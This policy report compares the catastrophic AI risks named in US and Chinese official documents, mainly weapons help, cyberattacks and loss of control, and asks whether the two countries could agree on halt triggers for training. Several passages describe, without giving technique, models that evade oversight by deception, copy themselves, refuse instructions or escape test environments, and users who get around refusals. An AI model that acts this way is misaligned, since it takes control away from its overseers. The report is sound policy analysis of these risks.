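# Catastrophic AI risks named in both US and Chinese official documents

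## What counts as an official AI risk document, and what is a halt trigger?

Catastrophic AI risks are dangers from artificial intelligence that could kill many people or damage a whole society. Examples include a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon and an AI system that people can no longer shut down. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, official bodies in both countries have published documents that list such risks.

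In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders signed an open letter asking for a pause in training advanced AI so that shared safety measures could catch up (Camp and Bachman, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). If only one country paused, the other could carry on, which raises the question of whether Washington and Beijing could agree on when to stop. They would need a danger that both recognise, and the lists of risks in their official documents are the best public evidence of which dangers those might be.

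### Who writes the documents

Most of the important US texts come from the President. Executive orders instruct federal agencies, and national security memoranda instruct the military and the intelligence services. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 and National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he replaced NSM-25 with his own memorandum, NSPM-11, three days after signing Executive Order 14409 on the security of frontier models. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes the replacement of NSM-25.

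The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical guidance, and Congress directed it to produce AI frameworks and standards. It published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a companion on generative AI in 2024. In April 2025, Camp and Bachman called the framework the most robust American approach to AI governance so far, but said it gave companies little guidance on what to do about the risks they uncover. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests frontier models. NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public reporting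 of the tests.

Congress can pass statutes that bind companies directly, but as of December 2026 its work on frontier AI had not gone beyond bills. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached*). By early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious proposals on frontier models, one of them a discussion draft (2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

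In China, the Communist Party leadership sets the direction, and the State Council, the country's cabinet, issues regulations and national plans. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules. A detailed official list of catastrophic risks appears only in a lower-level document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) has issued an edition every September since 2024. TC260 is part of China's official national standards body, according to the think tank IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, and it works on the Framework under the CAC's guidance.

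The named drafters changed between Framework 2.0 and the third edition. China's computer emergency centre, CNCERT, organised the work on Framework 2.0, according to the CAC announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors. For the third edition, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the release notice on the state news agency's site, names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre. It does not name CNCERT, but its list is open-ended, so CNCERT may still have been involved.

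English-language coverage tends to overstate the official rank of these texts. An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) describes Framework 3.0 as issued by "the Chinese government", but the cover names only TC260. The Framework is official in the sense that a state standards committee wrote it with the regulator's guidance, but it has much less authority than a State Council decision.

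### Four levels of authority

Binding laws and orders carry the most weight. American executive orders bind federal agencies, which can compel a company only where a statute gives them the power. For example, Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, but participation is voluntary for developers. The same section disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing of new models.

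A policy plan, such as the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, sets out what a government intends to do, which later orders and budgets must carry out. Voluntary standards and guidance, including NIST's framework and all three editions of TC260's, rank below policy plans. Diplomatic statements rank last. They address other governments, and no court or regulator enforces them.

| Document | Date | Issuer | Legal force | Status, December 2026 |
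|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | President Biden | Binding on US agencies | Revoked January 2025 |
| NSM-25 | October 2024 | President Biden | Binding on US national security agencies | Replaced June 2026 |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | White House | Policy plan | Current |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | President Trump | Binding on US agencies, voluntary for developers | In force |
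| NSPM-11 | June 2026 | President Trump | Binding on US national security agencies | In force |
| AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI companion | 2023, 2024 | NIST | Voluntary guidance | Current |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Chinese government | Diplomatic statement | Current; TC260 still cites it |
| Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | TC260 | Voluntary guidance | Succeeded by 2.0 |
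| Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | TC260, with CNCERT | Voluntary guidance | Succeeded by 3.0 |
| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | TC260 | Voluntary guidance | Current edition |
| Understanding on AI and nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Diplomatic statement | Not a treaty; Biden has left office |

A government can act more strictly than its documents require. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, although Order 14409 is voluntary for developers. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. They see one of the three proposals in Congress, which would require government approval before release, as a formal version of what the administration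 already does.

Chinese guidance can also become binding. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview from the state broadcaster CCTV, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng accepts that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory law but calls it a yardstick regulators can measure a company against. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025.

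A rescinded American order and a non-binding Chinese framework have much the same standing in a comparison of official fears. Both are evidence of what officials worried about when they wrote them, and neither commits a government to anything. Revocation also doesn't prove that the worry has gone. Trump's revoking order, reproduced in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), struck out 78 presidential actions at once. Its statement of purpose covers diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and regulation, but does not mention AI or dispute the dangers described in Biden's order.

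The Chinese evidence is weak for a different reason, because drafters can easily add risks to a list that binds nobody. An entry shows that they thought a danger worth naming, but it is little evidence of what Beijing would give up to avoid it. Framework 2.0 lists nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer treat how the Party ranks them as an open question. They also judge that the framework is mainly for a domestic audience and does not lay the groundwork for any specific international agreement.

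### Catastrophic risk, risk taxonomy and halt trigger

A catastrophic risk is a danger of mass casualties or of damage on the scale of a whole society. The term excludes harm to individual users, however serious. Both governments' documents cover both kinds of harm. Biden's order covers fraud, bias and lost jobs as well as weapons. The list in China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026) includes both false statements about private individuals and autonomous cyberattacks that could cause large-scale incidents without warning.

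TC260's Framework 3.0 uses the phrase "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) when it calls for work on consensus norms for dealing with them, but the passage sets no threshold for deaths or damage. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which came from a series of meetings mainly between Chinese and Western experts, similarly warns that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity. It is not an official document because the scientists who signed it spoke for themselves.

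A risk taxonomy is a document's sorted list of the dangers it recognises. An academic example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), has six headings:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyber offence
- sudden loss of control
- gradual loss of control
- environmental risk
- geopolitical risk

TC260 instead sorts risks by origin: those inherent in the technology, those arising from its application, and knock-on effects on society. The same danger can therefore appear under two headings. Framework 3.0 lists models that deceive their testers or refuse users' instructions as an inherent risk, but lists humans losing control of AI as a knock-on effect. A reader who compared only the headings would miss relevant parts of the Chinese text.

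A halt trigger is a condition agreed in advance that, once met, requires the parties to stop training or scaling frontier models. In a hypothetical example, Washington and Beijing agree on a laboratory test in which volunteers with no training in biology attempt the steps for growing a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Half have the AI model and half have only internet search. If the group with the model succeeds at least twice as often as the other group, both governments must order their companies to stop training larger models.

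A halt trigger needs more than a named danger. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a class of model partly by its potential for "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons, but the definition has no figure for "substantially" and no test. Order 14409 goes further on measurement, since the director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of the classified test, when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". But the consequence is an invitation to give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model, and training continues.

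Other dangerous industries have fixed limits, and the think tank CFG argues that advanced AI should have strict risk thresholds too. CFG uses dams as an example, but the United States introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams only in the late 1970s, after several had failed, including the Teton dam in 1976. A halt trigger for a catastrophic risk has to work before the first failure, so it must be based on what a model can do rather than on how many people have died.

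### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and translators translate it differently. On the cover of Framework 3.0, it appears as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. China Daily (2024) introduced the first edition as a framework on AI "security". For the same edition, the compliance news service DataGuidance used "safety" in the headline of *China* (2024) and "Security" in the text. IAPS used "safety/security" for a related Chinese standard.

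In American policy, "AI safety" and "AI security" refer to different programmes. The Congressional Research Service uses the first term for work such as aligning models with human values and the second for protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. It sees a shift from safety to security between Biden's order and Trump's. Because *anquan* can mean either, a Chinese title that uses the word doesn't show which one the text is about.

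Because *anquan* is a broad word, the documents also include entries that an English reader would not expect under "AI safety risks". Framework 3.0 has one on supply chains, in which TC260 complains that certain countries use export controls to cut off chips and software. A Chinese official would plainly consider this a matter of *anquan*, but few people in Washington would call it a safety risk, and the export controls are largely American. TC260 also translates other terms inconsistently. The adjective for knock-on risks (衍生) is "secondary" in one chapter heading and "derivative" in another. Comparisons that depend on a single word therefore have to rely on the Chinese text.

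### When two documents share a category

Two documents share a category of risk only if they name the same harm, the same kind of actor and the same feature of the AI system. Similar headings are weak evidence of this. In the weapons clause of Biden's order, the harm is the making or use of CBRN weapons, the actor is a non-expert, and the feature is the model's ability to make the work much easier. A Chinese entry about the same harm from an expert state laboratory would belong to a different category because the actor is different.

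The actor matters because the remedy depends on it. Framework 3.0 has one entry for attackers who direct complex cyberattacks with plain-language commands, and another for AI agents that launch attacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. Both could be labeled "AI cyberattack", but identity checks on customers might keep out the human attacker and would do nothing about the agent.

The documents can differ just as much in which feature of the system they describe. Biden's order covers models that escape human oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". Framework 3.0 uses *shikong* (失控), the Chinese term for loss of control, to describe a single robot's failure spreading through a group of machines in a warehouse or on a production line. A halt trigger built on tests for deception would not detect the warehouse fault, even though a translator could fairly use "loss of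 control" for both.

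## Which catastrophic risks do US documents name?

US officials have included CBRN weapons and cyberattacks in almost every list of AI dangers since October 2023. They have named loss of control less consistently. President Biden included it in his executive order, NIST left it out of its guidance on generative AI, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan treats it only as a research topic. Two House of Representatives texts from 2026 name it again.

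### Executive Order 14110

The catastrophic risks in Biden's order of 30 October 2023 appear inside the definition of a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and its training data had to be broad. It also had to suit a wide range of uses. Finally, it had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The Federal Register text gives three examples of how a model could pose such a risk:

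- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The list begins with "such as", so officials could have applied the definition to a model that posed some other serious risk. A model also met the definition regardless of its safeguards, so a chatbot that could explain how to make a nerve agent was covered even if it refused to. This was sensible, since users often find ways around refusals.

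The order's rules on red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its flaws, contain a slightly different list. Until NIST issued red-teaming guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four matters: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, is the most concrete form of lost control in the order, because a tester can observe whether it has happened, whereas identifying "evasion of oversight" takes a good deal of interpretation.

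The red-teaming list does not include chemical or nuclear weapons. Biden instead required the Department of Energy to build tools for testing whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. He left military AI to a separate memorandum.

### What a reporting threshold does

Biden's executive order used computing power as a stand-in for danger because nobody can test a model's knowledge of weapons before the model exists. Until the Commerce Secretary set better technical conditions, companies had to report on any model that took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications) to train. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, probably because a specialised model of genes or proteins could be dangerous at a fraction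 of the size of a general-purpose one.

Anyone with a computing cluster whose theoretical maximum was at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total capacity. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

A company that crossed Biden's reporting threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, its protection against intruders, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and how the model had performed in red-teaming. It could continue training while it reported. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

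Biden's order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer training a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The provisional threshold was again 10^26 operations. The order based these rules on an existing national emergency over cyberattacks, and the rules did not address weapons of mass destruction.

Computing power is useful as the basis for a halt trigger because a company can estimate it before training starts, but it is a poor measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a new model below the threshold may be more dangerous than an old one above it. A threshold set in 2023 would need regular revision, and the order told the Commerce Secretary to update the conditions as needed.

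### What survived the revocation

The reporting duty ended when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule by then. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

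Much of the work under Biden's order continued after its revocation because it had its own documents and offices. NIST's guidance remained available, and the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, kept working. NSM-25, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), fulfilled an instruction in the order but remained in force for more than sixteen months after the revocation. It directed the institute to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. The institute also had to test whether a model could act maliciously on its own or automate the development of other models with the same dangerous abilities.

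Trump's Order 14409 of June 2026 concentrates on cyber capabilities, and the Congressional Research Service finds some of its tasks similar to those in Biden's order. Bills before the House also use the 10^26 figure from Biden's order.

### NIST's guidance

Biden's order also told NIST to write a companion on generative AI for its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. The framework is a method for managing risk and does not list specific dangers. Under its four functions, an organisation "governs" by assigning responsibility for risk, "maps" the setting in which it will use a system, "measures" the risks it finds there and "manages" them in order of priority. NIST groups harms into those to people, to organisations and to wider ecosystems such as the financial system and the natural environment.

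NIST's framework does not mention CBRN weapons, and its discussion of security covers attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that use them. It addresses loss of control only implicitly, by recommending that organisations keep the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended function, and that they make someone responsible for switching it off.

In the framework, NIST also advises organisations to safely halt development and deployment where catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks sufficiently. Because this includes development, it applies to training as well as release, which is unusual among American texts. But NIST does not define "catastrophic" or "sufficiently", and leaves each organisation to judge its own case.

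The companion, known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, came out in July 2024 and is the nearest thing NIST has to a risk taxonomy. It sets out twelve risks and just over 200 suggested actions, which it arranges under the framework's four functions. Two of the twelve can be catastrophic as this comparison uses the word:

- CBRN information or capabilities, meaning easier access to knowledge or designs for such weapons
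- information security, which includes lower barriers to hacking and other cyberattacks

The other ten are confabulation (confident false statements), violent or hateful content, data privacy, environmental impact, harmful bias, human-AI configuration, information integrity, intellectual property, obscene content, and the integration of components from outside suppliers. Loss of control is not among them, as "human-AI configuration" covers people who trust a system too much, refuse to trust it at all or become emotionally attached to it.

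NIST's profile omits loss of control, one of the three dangers in the order that commissioned the profile. It covers only risks for which evidence already existed in 2024 and excludes speculative risks from more advanced systems. That rule would have excluded loss of control even if NIST's staff thought it important, so the omission is poor evidence that they thought it unimportant.

The AI Safety Institute went further on weapons and cyberattack in AI 800-1, its draft guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models. It published drafts in July 2024 and January 2025, the second just days before Biden left office. The institute asked developers to work out in advance how someone might misuse a planned model, decide how much risk they would accept, protect the weights from theft, and release the model only once they had the risk under control. The January draft added appendices on chemical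 and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. Because the guidance covers only deliberate misuse by people, it does not address a model that escapes its developer's control by itself.

### The AI Action Plan and CAISI

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The catastrophic risks are mostly in the part on international diplomacy and security. Officials acknowledged there that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new kinds of national security risk, and they named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, considered this passage on frontier models one of the plan's most promising because of that acknowledgment. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive also reported that the plan's concerns about frontier models centre on new forms of cyberattack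 and help with weapons of mass destruction.

The plan devotes a section to biological weapons. It would require laboratories with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. This screening could stop someone with a dangerous design from obtaining the DNA, regardless of which AI model helped with the design or which country the model came from.

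The plan drops much of Biden's wider list. It directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Risk Management Framework, and it has no equivalent of the Biden order's civil rights principle. Few of these deletions concern catastrophic risks. The two administrations disagreed sharply about AI and society, but they agreed, in nearly the same words, that models might help people make weapons or break into computers.

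Accounts of the 2025 AI Action Plan agree less about loss of control. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, lists interpretability research, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, among the plan's priorities. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation went further, placing investment in interpretability, control and robustness "at the heart" of the plan and calling the opacity of current models a serious national security risk. The plan itself supports the research on narrower grounds, arguing that officials cannot easily use an unpredictable system in defence or other settings where lives are at stake. It does not list a model that deceives its overseers as a danger, although such a model would be unpredictable.

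CAISI is responsible for most of the testing. According to the House Science Committee (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed and restructured the centre in June 2025, making it the industry's main government contact for AI testing and research. He told it to evaluate American and foreign models for national security risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Action Plan also assigned it to work with frontier developers on those evaluations and help prepare the teams that respond to cyber incidents.

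Lutnick's examples closely match what the institute was to test under NSM-25, except that he leaves out autonomous behaviour. He introduces them with "such as", so CAISI could still test for it. But CAISI has limited staff and will probably start with the dangers he named. The omission matters because CAISI would be the obvious body to design the test if the United States ever wanted a halt trigger for loss of control.

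### The 2026 bills in Congress

A Commerce Secretary created CAISI, and a later one could close it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to put it into law in a discussion draft of June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, although the section establishing it would expire three years after enactment. The draft would also bring state laws on the development of AI models under federal control. Trump had sought a single national policy in a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

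For this comparison, the most useful part of the draft is its definition of "catastrophic risk", which has numbers in it. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage to property. A frontier model must cause that harm in one of these ways:

- by giving help with CBRN weapons that is not publicly available
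- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

The draft's threshold is fairly low. A bad coach crash can injure 50 people, so the draft would count some events that fall well short of mass casualties or damage to a whole society. But it excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, and therefore most American military use of AI.

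The numbers measure the size of the disaster, not the model's abilities. The draft would let each large developer choose the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous and require it to publish them in a "frontier AI framework". Licensed outside auditors would then judge whether the developer had reduced the risk enough, which the draft defines as the model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. A company could in principle pass that test with a very dangerous model if it expected large enough benefits. Two governments could not easily share such a test, because each would count the benefits to its own economy and security.

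Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented the draft as a way to gather comments before formal introduction (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). In late July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It keeps the figures for deaths and damage but requires the harm to come from a single incident, and it does not count a fall in share prices as lost property.

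The July bill covers more cyberattacks than the June draft, which covered only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The draft's definition would have excluded an attack in which a criminal gang directed a model step by step. The July bill adds "cyber weapon" to the clause on CBRN weapons, so it also covers models that help people carry out cyberattacks.

Obernolte both added and removed provisions on loss of control. The July bill would require a developer to treat it as a critical safety incident if its own model used deception to undermine the developer's controls, but only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The bill omits the June draft's requirement that developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, including the risk that it gets around an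 oversight mechanism. That matters because a company can lose control of a model internally long before any customer uses it.

Both texts define a frontier model by Biden's figure of 10^26 operations. The July bill would allow a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to raise the figure but not lower it. Raising it would protect small firms whose models pose little danger, but catching dangerous models would require lowering it, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given ability requires.

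According to a summary by the tracking site PolicyRisk, the *FRONTIER Act* would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to suspend or limit models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill comes closer to a halt trigger than any other American text since 2023. But it defines "imminent" only as "present or impending", so the decision would depend on an official's judgement in each case, not on a result that both Washington and Beijing could check.

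None of this is law. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and it was still pending before Energy and Commerce when the site recorded its status. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Senate talks on a bipartisan bill had also stalled by late September.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord. Its steps include internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility that these steps will become law.

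### The US list by document

In the table, "named" means that the text lists the danger as a risk, and "implied" means that it includes measures to address the danger without listing it. The military AI column covers risks from the use of AI by the armed forces or by an adversary.

| Document | CBRN weapons | Cyberattack using AI | Loss of control | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Absent | Absent | Implied | Absent |
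| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Named | Named | Named | Implied |
| Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1 (2024) | Named | Named | Absent | Absent |
| Misuse guidance, AI 800-1 (drafts, 2024 and 2025) | Named | Named | Absent | Absent |
| NSM-25 (2024) | Named | Named | Implied | Named |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | Named | Named | Implied | Implied |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft, June 2026) | Named | Named, for autonomous attacks only | Named | Absent |
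| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) | Named | Named | Named | Absent |

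## Which catastrophic risks do Chinese documents name?

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the most detailed official Chinese list of AI dangers. Its first edition, in September 2024, listed weapons of mass destruction, cyber weapons and AI that seizes control from people. TC260 has since moved these dangers between headings, explained them more fully and added a system for grading them. The current edition, from September 2026, has new sections on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for users.

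### Three classes of risk

In Framework 3.0, TC260 defines its three classes of risk by looking at AI as a product, a tool and a science. As a product of information technology, AI has inherent risks, which are flaws in its models, data and computing equipment. As a tool, it creates application risks because people can misuse it, by accident or on purpose. As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, it creates derivative risks because it can upset social structures, the environment, culture and ethics. TC260 includes AI's escape from human control among the derivative risks.

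Suppose a hospital uses a model to read scans. If tampered training data made the model miss tumours, that would be an inherent risk. Using a similar model to forge medical records would be an application risk, and radiologists losing their jobs would be a derivative risk.

Framework 3.0 lists both poorly labelled training data and a model that breaks out of its test environment as inherent risks, so its classes do not indicate how serious a risk is.

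### Framework 1.0 (September 2024)

The first edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), has only two classes of risk, inherent and application, and lists 13 risks in each. Two of the 26 are plainly catastrophic, and both are application risks. The first is the misuse of dual-use (civilian and military) technology. This entry covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, missiles, and cyber weapons that attack a wide range of targets. Everyday cyberattacks, such as phishing and password cracking, have a separate entry. The second catastrophic risk is AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future".

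TC260 put uncontrollable AI last on the list, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes to the traditional social order. That position is weak evidence of how seriously the drafters took the danger. Their remedies are more revealing, and suggest that they had some idea of how to keep weapons knowledge out of a model but not of how to keep control of one. For weapons, they advised developers to keep sensitive data out of training and to trace how people use AI systems. For uncontrollable AI, the only technical measure in their table of countermeasures is emergency controls on AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. Those controls would do little about a model that had copied itself to computers elsewhere.

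### Framework 2.0 (September 2025)

TC260 added the derivative class a year later. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the class covers the wider effects of mass adoption, such as lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies and threats to education. Geopolitechs lists AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control under this class, and access to weapons knowledge under application risks. It says Framework 1.0 used the same layout, but that edition had no derivative class.

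The second edition also gave catastrophic risks more space. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes a new principle against runaway risks to human survival. Sheehan and Singer find a deeper discussion of weapons misuse and loss of human control, including proposals for "circuit breakers" in extreme situations. These would stop a system that is already running, unlike a halt trigger, which would stop the training of the next one. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an expert commentary that the new edition had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

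Sheehan and Singer also call Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. TC260 warned that criminals could use them to train "malicious models", and that a flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it. It proposed assessing more carefully how flaws spread, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

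In Framework 3.0, TC260 adds that users might remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that nobody can repair every copy. The framework also prohibits certain uses of downloaded open-source models, according to a CCTV interview reposted by the Chinese-language news site 华侨网. The framework is voluntary, so TC260 would need a regulator to enforce these prohibitions. Open weights also limit what a halt trigger could achieve, because stopping the next training run doesn't affect a dangerous model that people have already downloaded.

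### Framework 3.0 (September 2026)

TC260 released the third edition on 14 September 2026 at the opening in Jinan of China's annual cybersecurity week. In the preface, TC260 describes AI's move from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and raises a longer-term worry that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and may develop faster than people can foresee or control. Framework 1.0 did not mention AI that improves itself. In the US, NSM-25 had already asked for tests of a related danger, models that automate the development of other models.

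The application class now has three new groups of risks:

- **Agents:** misused identities or permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory
- **Embodied AI**, meaning robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world: mistaken perception, physical accidents, harm from close contact with people, and failures that spread between machines
- **Cybersecurity:** easier attacks, outdated defences, and agents that attack computer systems on their own

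In the interview published by China Daily, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls the separate treatment of agents and embodied AI a structural shift in governance. He argues that people projected real-world activity into cyberspace in the internet era, and that agents now reverse this because their online actions have physical effects.

Most of the new entries on agents and robots describe ordinary failures. An agent with a stolen password might empty one person's bank account, and a surgical robot might injure one patient. The damage could be catastrophic if the same failure affected thousands of machines or a vital service such as the electricity grid. TC260 allows for this in its entry on groups of machines but does not say how large a failure must be to count as catastrophic.

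Appendix 2, a framework for managing the risks of agents, takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with three for the appendix on grading. The drafters also had more evidence than in 2024, when Framework 1.0 described uncontrollable AI as a future problem. Framework 3.0 includes a box of cases that the industry had already reported.

The sentence on consensus norms for catastrophic risks is in the introduction to the principles, and the equivalent passage in Framework 1.0 has no similar sentence. TC260 proposes only to study such norms, and does not say who would have to agree to them or what they would require. In the same sentence, it makes promoting AI innovation the first priority. Both a Chinese negotiator who supports talks on a halt trigger and a Chinese opponent of a halt could cite the sentence.

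The evidence that the third edition covers weapons is weaker. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an essay for the US think tank SCSP, Lee (2026) writes that the CAC's latest governance framework recognises biological risks from AI as well as loss of control. However, Lee's source is a Chinese news report whose URL is dated 1 September, almost two weeks before Framework 3.0 was released, so the report may describe another text.

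### How the grading system works

Framework 1.0 contained only the idea of sorting AI systems into grades. In 2.0, according to SESEC, TC260 introduced five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on three factors, which TC260 kept in Framework 3.0:

- the system's level of intelligence
- the nature of the application, or what people use the system for
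- the scale of the application

For example, a film-recommendation service and a system that runs a city's electricity grid might use the same model and so have the same level of intelligence. The grid system should still receive a higher grade because a mistake could cut off power to millions of people. TC260 wants the safety measures to match the grade.

Sheehan and Singer consider the grading system high-level and somewhat bureaucratic. The drafters want each sector's regulator to adapt it, so health and transport regulators could set different boundaries between levels. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. SESEC says the standard will cover methods for classifying and grading AI applications, which suggests that it will apply to particular uses of AI rather than to models themselves.

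The third edition puts more weight on grading, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state radio network's website. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the edition, described three layers of checking, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' guardrails. Tests of guardrails would not measure what a model could do without them.

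The grading system would be hard to use for deciding when to stop training, because two of its three factors depend on how people use a model. A model still in training has no users and no application, so an assessor would have to guess at both. Biden's computing threshold avoided that problem but was a poor measure of danger. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer mention a duty to stop training when a risk reaches the "extremely serious" level.

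### Does TC260 have a tier near 10^26 operations?

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, claims that TC260's framework has a dedicated tier for advanced systems near 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order and in the 2026 House texts. If so, this shared computing threshold would be the most concrete common ground between the two countries' documents.

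The closest thing in Framework 1.0 is a proposal to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold". TC260 gave no number for the threshold, and the phrase mixes computing power with reasoning ability. The proposal also covers systems in particular industries, whatever their size. It would require registered systems to be protected throughout their life, including during research and development, but would not require a halt.

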